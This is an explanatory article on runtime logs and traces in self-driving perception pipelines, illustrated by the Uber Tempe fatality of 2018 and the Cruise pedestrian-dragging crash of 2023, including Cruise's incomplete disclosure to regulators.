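# Runtime logs and diagnostic traces for machine perception: finding faults, detecting attacks and reviewing accidents

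## What a perception pipeline does and what it can record

Self-driving cars and mobile robots carry cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses). The perception pipeline is a chain of software modules that turns the sensors' measurements into a list of nearby objects, their motion and the free space around them. A separate planning module uses this list to choose a path and a speed. If the list lacks a pedestrian, the vehicle may fail to brake, and if it contains a car where there is only a shadow, the vehicle may brake for nothing.

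A log is any stored record of what a perception system received, computed or did. Developers use logs to find the module that caused a wrong output, and security researchers use them to look for signs that someone deliberately fooled a sensor. After a crash, investigators use them to work out what the software registered and when. All three groups depend on what the vehicle stored at the time, because most intermediate results disappear from memory within a fraction of a second.

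### From sensor data to a list of objects

The published design of Autoware, an open-source driving system, is detailed enough to trace one camera image and one lidar sweep through it. The sweep is a three-dimensional cloud of points. The image adds colour, shape and texture, which help to recognise the objects the points belong to, according to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025), a comparison of Autoware with Apollo, another open-source system.

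The pipeline first detects objects. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0, in which two modules process the sweep in parallel. A neural network (CenterPoint, by default) searches a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. It outputs boxes with a position, size, class and confidence score, and drops candidates that score below 0.35. A simpler procedure removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters, which have a position and an outline but no class. In configurations that also use cameras for detection, another network draws labelled two-dimensional boxes on the image.

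Fusion combines the two sensors' outputs by finding which camera box each lidar cluster falls into and giving the cluster that box's class. The resulting object has its position from the lidar and its label from the camera.

A detection still belongs to a single frame. In *Object*, a message definition from the Robot Operating System (ROS), on which Autoware runs, a detected object is guaranteed only a valid position and shape, while an object matched across several frames should also have a valid velocity and acceleration. Autoware's tracker does this matching and keeps a track for each object, which is a running record with an ID and an estimated velocity. The tracker takes up to 12 streams of detections, moves its existing tracks forward to the time of the new detections, matches detections to tracks, updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones.

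The tracker publishes its tracks ten times a second, each projected forward to the moment of publication. An earlier Autoware design waited for both of its inputs and published nothing for a frame if either was missing, whereas the current tracker uses whatever inputs arrive. This is probably better for driving, but it makes the log harder to read, because tracks can keep appearing for a while after a detector has stopped working. Someone who looks only at the tracks may not notice the failure.

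Finally, a prediction module adds the objects' likely future paths. Planning receives the objects, the obstacle points, a grid map that marks blind spots, and the states of the traffic lights. Autoware's interface description, *Perception*, lists the data planning receives for each object: an ID, the probability that the object exists, a probability for each class, position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, a shape, and the predicted paths.

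### Levels of record

A recorder can copy the data at any of these points and also store information about the system itself. Each level of recording provides information that the others don't.

| Level | Typical content | A question that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Images, lidar points, radar returns | Was the pedestrian visible to the sensor at all? |
| Outputs inside the neural network | Layer activations, scores before the cut-off | Did the network have a candidate in the right place and drop it at 0.34? |
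| Detections | Class, confidence and box from each detector | Which detector missed the pedestrian in this frame? |
| Tracks | ID, position, speed, class history | Did the tracker treat one pedestrian as a string of new objects? |
| Sensor health | Error codes, temperature, blocked-lens warnings | Had the camera reported trouble before the image went bad? |
| Timing | Capture, start and finish times | How old was the image when fusion used it? |
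| Versions | Software build, network weights, calibration | Which weights and which sensor alignment produced this output? |

If the detections and tracks were not recorded, anyone who has the raw data and the exact software versions can try to regenerate them by replay, which means feeding the recorded data through the software again. But raw data takes up a lot of storage, and a second run may differ from the first. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, argue for using intermediate outputs because they are more compact than raw data and more informative than the final output alone.

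All this assumes a pipeline with stages. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) separates module-based systems from end-to-end ones, which consist entirely of machine-learning models. Engineers can inspect a module-based system stage by stage. An end-to-end system is harder to inspect, and many existing debugging methods do not work on it because they assume access to internal modules. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes one such system, the Alpamayo model, in combination with Autoware. The network takes images from several cameras and the vehicle's recent motion, and produces a trajectory with a written explanation. A recorder can still store the images, the trajectory, the explanation and the network's internal activations, but there may be no list of objects to check against the images. The explanation is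 a weak substitute for that list because it comes from the same network and may not match the computation that produced the trajectory.

### What turns a log into a trace

Even if a vehicle has stored every level in the table, an investigator who finds a wrong object in the final list still has to work out which image and which sweep it came from. A trace is a log whose entries are linked, so that the investigator can follow an output back through the modules to its inputs.

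The links require a shared clock. If the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the lidar's, the log will show false delays or hide real ones. The log must also record capture time, when the sensor made the measurement, separately from processing time, when a module worked on it. Each output needs its own identifier and those of its inputs.

Here is an invented record for one object. A car is turning at a junction at 20 degrees per second when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 18 metres away. The record covers the first lidar sweep with enough points on the pedestrian to form a cluster. Times are in seconds after 14:05 on the shared clock. The lidar stamps each sweep at its end, when the beam points forward.

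| Entry | Inputs | Capture time | Ready at | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C-88213 | Front camera | 12.300 | 12.330 | Picture |
| Sweep L-44107 | Roof lidar | 12.400 | 12.410 | Point cloud |
| Camera detection D-90 | C-88213 | 12.300 | 12.370 | Pedestrian, 0.81, image box |
| Lidar cluster K-31 | L-44107 | 12.400 | 12.480 | 23 points, 18 m away, no class |
| Fused object F-12 | K-31, D-90 | 12.400 and 12.300 | 12.485 | Class unknown: cluster lies outside the box |
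| Track T-512 | F-12 | 12.400 | 12.495 | New track, speed not yet known |
| Object sent to planning | T-512 | Projected to 12.500 | 12.500 | Unknown object, 18 m away |

A header goes with the record: software build 4.2, detector weights W-17, calibration of 3 March, no error reported by the front camera.

Planning received an "unknown object" where there was a pedestrian. D-90 shows that the camera detector had found the pedestrian with a score of 0.81, although the last row alone suggests that it had not. The capture times explain why fusion did not match this detection to the lidar cluster. Fusion compared a sweep from 12.400 with an image from 12.300, and the car turned by 2 degrees in between. At 18 metres this shifts the pedestrian by about 63 centimetres, roughly the width of a person, so the cluster fell beside the box. The next image, C-88214, was due at about 12.430 but arrived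 at 12.520. A log with only the "ready at" column would have shown the camera result 110 milliseconds ahead of the lidar result, and a reader could easily have attributed the gap to a slow lidar module.

One of Autoware's optional networks combines cameras and lidar, and it uses the last image from each camera even when that image is old. Autoware recommends against such methods where camera data often drops out.

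Ordinary message formats include only part of the information needed for a trace. The fields that Autoware lists for an object include its ID but no reference to the detections it came from, so a recording of that message alone is a log and would need more data to become a trace. Someone could try to reconstruct the links from times and positions, but this would involve some guesswork in a crowd. One Apollo message type comes closer. The definitions copied in *Planning-Apollo6.0 planning module protobuf定义* give a single sensor's measurement its own sensor ID, object ID, timestamp and, for cameras, image box.

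### Faults, failures and attacks

In the invented record, the unknown label is a failure, meaning wrong output or behaviour that someone can observe. The fault is the defect that caused it, which might be a loose camera cable, an overloaded processor or a fusion module that accepts old images without checking. The same distinction applies to a real case mentioned by Han and colleagues, in which the Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes. The wrong altitudes and the hard landing they led to are both failures, and neither shows what the defect in the range finder was.

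Fault detection establishes that something is wrong, and fault localisation identifies the sensor, module or piece of code responsible. (Driving software also uses "localisation" for the vehicle finding its own position; "positioning" avoids the confusion.) Fault localisation is much harder than detection, and researchers have studied it less. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers on debugging automated driving systems, got 6,641 results, screened the 2,000 most relevant and kept 15.

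Their study proposes a standard vocabulary. Testing finds that a system fails, and debugging follows. They split debugging into simplification, localisation, explanation and repair. Simplification looks for the smallest set of road users or moments that still produces the failure. Localisation looks for the smallest set of elements inside the system that the failure depends on, and can narrow it to a module, a particular message or lines of code. Explanation describes how the failure arose and spread in terms a person can follow, and repair changes the faulty elements so that the failure no longer occurs. The vehicle's recordings limit how far localisation can go. If the recorder saved no messages and replay cannot regenerate them, nobody can identify the faulty one.

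Even a good log may leave several possible causes. Shaw and colleagues point out that if a car fails to stop for another vehicle, perception may have missed the vehicle or the control module may not have sent the brake signal. A record of correct detections would be evidence against the first explanation, which matters because, according to them, bugs are often concentrated in planning. Han and colleagues encounter the same problem within perception, where two different causes can trigger the same check.

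Deliberate attacks make this worse. An adversarial input is a physical object, signal or image that someone makes to cause a wrong perception output. If the log entry for a stop sign is "speed-limit sign, 0.92", the cause could be low sun on a dirty lens or a sticker designed to confuse the detector. The detector reduces millions of pixel values to a class, a score and four box coordinates. Many different images produce the same six values, so those values alone can't show which cause was responsible.

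The raw image would probably settle this case, since a person could see the sticker. But an attacker who fires laser pulses into a lidar creates false returns that the sensor stores as ordinary points. The phantom object is then in the raw data too, and the evidence against it has to come from elsewhere, such as a camera that shows an empty road. No sensor records intent either, so telling graffiti from a designed pattern on a sign can require someone to examine the sign itself.

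### Keeping the data and running it again

The simplest recorder writes everything to disk as it arrives, which is called continuous recording. *Rosbag2*, the standard recording tool for ROS 2, does this by default. It also has a snapshot mode, which keeps the most recent messages in a ring buffer in memory, overwriting the oldest, and saves them only on request. The event that prompts the request, such as a collision or an error message, is called the trigger.

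A ring buffer saves a great deal of storage, but someone must decide in advance what will count as important, and a near miss that sets off no trigger is not kept. The buffer must also be long enough to include the cause of an event. One of Rosbag2's example settings keeps the last 10 seconds, up to 50 megabytes. An uncompressed high-definition colour image takes about 6 megabytes, so with a camera at ten frames a second, that buffer would hold less than one second.

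A vehicle may publish essential data, such as its map and the positions of its sensors, only once, at start-up, and those messages will have left the buffer long before a crash. Rosbag2 has an option that keeps the last copy of such messages and puts it at the start of each saved file. It can also report how many messages were lost during recording, which helps to tell whether a dead sensor or an overloaded recorder caused a gap in the log.

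Recorded data can be replayed in two ways. In open-loop replay, the software processes the recorded data, but its decisions do not affect the next image. This can show whether a new detector would have found a pedestrian, but not whether the car would then have stopped in time, because the recorded car's motion is fixed. In closed-loop replay, the software runs in a simulated world that responds to its decisions, so if the car brakes, the next image shows the pedestrian from further away than it would have otherwise. Shaw and colleagues make a similar distinction between offline datasets and online environments, which include real roads. Closed-loop replay can be used to investigate more questions, but the results depend on how well the simulator imitates the sensors and the other road users.

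Neither kind is sure to reproduce the original failure. Results can depend on the order and timing of inputs and on how the operating system allocates processor time, and some simulators also vary from run to run. Rosbag2 plays messages in the order the recorder received them, unless the user chooses publication order. If the camera software had published C-88214, the late image in the invented record, on time and the delay arose in transit, replaying in publication order would remove the delay, and the pedestrian might well get the right label.

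## Tempe, 2018: an object log that showed why a detected pedestrian was not avoided

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, and a human operator behind the wheel was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

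The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor output before the crash. The data included the classes and predicted paths that the automated driving system had assigned to Herzberg, so the investigators could trace how these changed.

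### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead and had walked about 3 metres out from the median. The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (71 km/h). The ADS could class an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). This table condenses the NTSB timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Class assigned | Predicted path | System action |
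|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | Detects her for the first time and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary; outside the car's path | Treats her as a new object with no history or known speed |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary; outside the car's path | Starts again without history |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Uses her history and the goal assigned to a vehicle |
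| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Drops her history at each change |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary; outside the car's path | Starts again without history |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Uses her history and the goal assigned to a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
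| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | – | Switches off when the operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

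### Why the prediction kept starting afresh

The ADS predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the ADS had previously detected it. The goal depended on the object's class. If the ADS classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and assumed that the object would stay where it was.

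When the ADS changed Herzberg's class, it stopped using her earlier positions. The sensors were still detecting her, but the ADS predicted her path as if she were a new object. It changed her class to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, so its prediction at 2.5 seconds used only a tenth of a second of history. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres in that time. Over 5.6 seconds she covers more than 8 metres, which is enough to show that she is crossing the road.

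The lost history explains only part of the error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the ADS had a little history to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would be expected to. The goals therefore also contributed to the error. According to the Board, path prediction relied on other factors too, so the timeline can't show how much of the error came from each cause.

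Classifying Herzberg correctly would probably have solved the problem only if the ADS had kept that classification. The ADS did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. This was a serious gap for a car on city streets. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

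It is less clear why the ADS never classed her as a pedestrian. One passage of the Board's report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while the analysis treats classification as a separate problem and says identifying objects is challenging for any ADS. The timeline gives only the class the ADS chose, without scores for the alternatives. "Pedestrian" may have scored almost as high as the chosen class throughout, or the bicycle at her side may have made its score very low. Engineers would need the scores, and perhaps the network's internal outputs, to find out.

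### Why the car did not brake hard

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS had a plan to avoid Herzberg, but it depended on her standing still. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the ADS held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began.

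After the delay, the ADS would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it planned only a gradual slowdown at 0.2 seconds.

Besides the delay, the car was held back by a limit on how quickly it could increase its braking. Deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Removing only the delay would therefore not have let the car reach that maximum before impact.

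Harder braking at about that time might have saved her. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

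### Testing the explanation

The car detected Herzberg, although the most natural explanation for a crash like this is that the sensors missed the pedestrian in the dark. A columnist at Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, first guessed that nobody had time to react. After reading about the police report, the columnist withdrew this guess but still wrote that the car had failed to "see" Herzberg.

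Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds. The ADS then tracked her until the crash, so the car had sensor data on her in time. The video seems to suggest otherwise because she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, both in the ADS's forward camera and in a separate dashboard camera. The ADS also reported no sensor failures, but this is weaker evidence, since a sensor can degrade without reporting an error. The cameras' contribution is less certain. The Board's analysis lists lidar, radar and camera together as detecting an object at 5.6 seconds, while the timeline attributes that detection to radar and every later classification to lidar.

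The Volvo's standard control modules held 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and nothing on driver assistance, because those functions were off. Speed, steering and braking data alone would have shown investigators a car travelling steadily at 44 to 45 mph, then slowing to 39 mph over the last second and a half, with a steering movement just before impact and braking only afterwards.

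The car was slowing down for a right turn at the next junction, a plan the ADS had made 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator could easily conclude that the ADS had noticed the pedestrian late and had started to brake for her. Someone who knew about the turn might conclude instead that the sensors had missed her altogether. Either mistake could have led engineers to improve the sensors and leave in place the rule that discarded tracking history.

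The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the public case file, describes how Uber also ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. This September 2018 version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer held back emergency braking. It classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

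This is good evidence that the sensor data contained enough information for the car to avoid her. It is weaker evidence about which defect mattered most, because Uber had changed several things at once, including some unrelated to the crash, and reported the results itself. A more informative test would have changed one rule at a time, starting with the tracking history.

Even a detailed log took some work to interpret. ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, a news report on the Board's preliminary findings of May 2018, gives the order of classes as unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. The final timeline starts with "vehicle", from radar. The *Vehicle Automation Report* contains both versions, with "other" as the initial class in its text and "vehicle" in its table. METRO Magazine reported that, according to the preliminary findings, the system was not designed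 to alert the operator, but the final timeline includes an alert at 0.2 seconds. These differences do not affect the main conclusion, but they are a reason to publish the underlying log entries along with the summary.

### Findings that needed other evidence

The log recorded the repeated changes in the pedestrian's classification and the predictions that followed, but not the reasons for the system's design. Investigators needed Uber's explanation to learn that the one-second delay was a deliberate precaution against false alarms, and a description of the software to learn that a rule, not a malfunction, had caused the missing history.

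The NTSB also depended on Uber for the object data. Where Uber's records of the car's motion overlapped with those in Volvo's modules, the NTSB checked that the two agreed. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB could not use them to check those classifications.

Most of the evidence about the operator came from sources other than the object log. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and back at the road about 1 second before it. The phone she had put there was outside the camera's view, but a streaming service's records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed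 the route and let operators flag unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before impact.

Police and investigators went back to the road at night to find out whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash. An officer in dark clothes stood in for Herzberg. The investigators found the street much better lit than the video suggested, and nothing would have blocked the operator's view. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

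Investigators learned from company records and interviews that Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. They also learned that Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were using their phones, but that supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works), and it attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed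 outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

The probable cause does not list the software's errors as a separate item. The Board expected an experimental system to make mistakes in classification and prediction, and it criticized Uber for not adequately managing the resulting risk. The object log shows why the ADS failed to avoid Herzberg. The operator, who was a second safeguard, also failed, and the evidence for that came largely from a camera pointed at the driver's seat and the records of a streaming service.

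## San Francisco, 2023: a misread impact and an incomplete disclosure

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. It belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, and had nobody inside. The taxi's recordings covered the whole event, but three regulators still did not know about the dragging after Cruise's first briefings.

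Two outside firms investigated for the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the law firm's report with Exponent's analysis as an appendix, after removing confidential technical details. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete.

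### From the first detection to the last stop

The taxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both set off. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking.

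This table condenses Exponent's timeline. Zero is the moment when the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Response of the taxi's ADS |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She is on the pavement before the junction | Detects her by lidar, classes her as a pedestrian and starts a track |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Still tracks her correctly; predicts that she will stay out of the taxi's path |
| −2.9 to −1.9 | The Nissan carries her on its hood and roof | Begins to lose her class and track intermittently |
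| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | Does not brake yet |
| −0.3 | She is lying in front of the taxi | Classes her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | – | Brakes and steers right because it detects occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision, but places it on the taxi's side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second | – |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off with her underneath | Tries to pull over |
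| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned out of step with the others | Registers a malfunction and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | – |

Cruise wrote in a blog post that the taxi "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent was slightly more cautious, writing that the collision may not have been avoidable. To miss her, the ADS would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was just when she landed in the lane. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

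However, Exponent counted the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. The ADS had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for such a collision when it planned the taxi's path. Braking more than 0.25 seconds before impact might also have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not work out by how much.

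### Why the taxi drove on

After a collision, the ADS estimated the severity and chose how to stop. The estimate depended partly on where the object had hit the car, which the ADS determined from the object's track just before the impact.

That track was wrong because the pedestrian was lying so close to the taxi that the lidars used for tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The ADS therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the side impact triggered a milder response, and the taxi pulled over in the outermost lane.

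The taxi was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but the ADS's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the ADS did not recognize the taxi's position as a place to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, though by Exponent's own account, correcting either one would probably have kept the taxi where it was.

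The pedestrian's class was unstable in this log, as Elaine Herzberg's had been in Tempe, but this did not affect what the taxi did after the impact, because the ADS treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The wrong position caused the harm, though an engineer who remembered the Tempe case might have blamed the classifier.

The taxi's health records did not show the cause either. Exponent found no reported hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Technicians had recalibrated the right front camera that morning, and their tests confirmed that this had fixed the problem.

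The log also shows that the dragging ended after 20 feet because the ADS detected a mismatch in wheel rotation, which it treated as a malfunction. Cruise's taxis could otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a whole block while looking for a place to pull over. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the taxi had stopped when it detected interference with its tire, but the ADS had no track of a person under the car at that point.

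### Hidden from the lidar, visible to a camera

Exponent used Webviz, Cruise's own viewing software, to compare the camera images with the ADS's recorded outputs frame by frame. This comparison distinguishes two failures that would look very similar in a list of objects.

Only one of the pedestrian's legs was visible before the impact, so a better classifier could have done little. A more cautious rule might have helped, such as keeping the vehicle stopped after any impact whose location is uncertain.

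After the impact, her feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera until the taxi's final stop. The ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so better recognition could have helped. Without the images, an investigator could not have told whether she was out of sight or visible but unrecognised, which is one argument for storing images as well as detected objects.

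Exponent did not use the video to judge how visible the pedestrian would have been to a human driver, because cameras and human eyes respond to light differently.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the automated driving system in 950 vehicles. It told the regulator that its new software would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash.

### How the recording reached people

Cruise gave an incomplete account even though it had a complete record. Within hours of the crash, it had five versions of the video, and only the longest showed the dragging.

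| Length | When it became available | Content | Audience outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | Minutes after the crash | Both impacts, but not the taxi moving off again | Police |
| 21 seconds | 10:04 p.m. | A slowed-down version that ends at about the taxi's impact | Journalists |
| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m. | The Nissan's impact only | Probably none |
| 45 seconds, nine cameras | 2:14 a.m. | The whole event | City agencies and federal regulators; probably California's regulators |
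| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m. | Ends before the taxi hits her | Probably none |

Cruise processed the 45-second video as a priority, but its system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded all of the taxi's data, a delay of more than four hours. At 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity, an engineer, had posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the taxi had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath. He had worked this out from data sent to the remote assistance centre.

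Cruise had other evidence that it did not use promptly. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and the pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database that day or later, but its access log could not show who had looked at which picture. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the remote assistance staff seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. Notes from Cruise's interviews give this some support, since one operator described seeing and hearing the bumps. But the interviews took place more than a week later, and Quinn Emanuel could not question the operators itself.

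Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press team was still telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her. The company's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. They had good reason to correct those reports, but their correction was misleading.

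### What the regulators saw and heard

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at its meetings on 3 October and wait for questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, met Cruise by video call at 10:30 a.m. Notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting describe the taxi's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". During the call, the engineer's internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. Someone remarked, probably about the rescue, that the last thing one would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise added that the taxi had done that. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

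An hour after the NHTSA call began, Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended with the taxi's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full video playing, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Investigators could time the taxi's movements to a hundredth of a second, but a forensic check of the engineer's computer could not establish which file he had played. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video, and that connection problems may well have hidden the dragging. It considered the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words.

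The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services, heard about the crash by telephone. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video. The CPUC analyst he spoke to denied this in a sworn statement, although internal messages from before the dispute support the employee's account. Neither side claims he mentioned the dragging.

At 3:30 p.m. the video finally played without trouble for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They asked to see it again up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise confirmed that it was. This meeting is the best evidence for Cruise's approach, because the officials worked out what had happened. But a Cruise employee seeing the video for the first time noticed only that the taxi moved again, not that it dragged the woman.

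No such technical problem explains why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out that the taxi had pulled the pedestrian forward. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and company lawyers reviewed it without raising the omission. In the second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. It did not mention the dragging until its report of 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to revise the account.

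### Sanctions and the question of intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the taxi's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. In January 2024 it offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case in which, according to Fortune (2024), the fine could have reached $1.5 million. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a May 2024 news report that Cruise had paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

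Under a consent order of September 2024, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million on Cruise. The company had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add missing details. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the order had a term of two years, with an optional third, and required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and meet with the agency every quarter.

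Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude towards regulators. It argued mainly that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA, and shown it to city agencies, if it had meant to hide the dragging from the DMV. The firm also heard second-hand that an employee had said after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

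In November 2024 Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets agreed conditions. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that prosecutors credited Cruise for its prompt internal investigation and offer to cooperate.

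The admission weakens the law firm's conclusion, at least about the written report, though the agreement meant that the evidence was never tested at trial. Luu, an engineer who republished the Quinn Emanuel report, is more sympathetic, arguing that the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. That may explain how so many people let the omission pass, but it is a poor defence for a company that needed regulators' permission to operate.

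The timing of the first written report supports arguments on both sides. NHTSA had already had the full video for about an hour when Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., so it is hard to see why Cruise would have planned to conceal the dragging from that agency. But by then Cruise's engineers had presented a chart of the taxi's second movement at two internal meetings, one of them with more than 100 invitees.

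## Tesla, 2019 to 2026: late camera warnings and crash data that were hard to find

In two cases involving Tesla, unlike at Cruise, the first problem was finding the data. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify the relevant crashes in its own records, and it told the family of a woman killed in 2019 that it did not have the recording they wanted.

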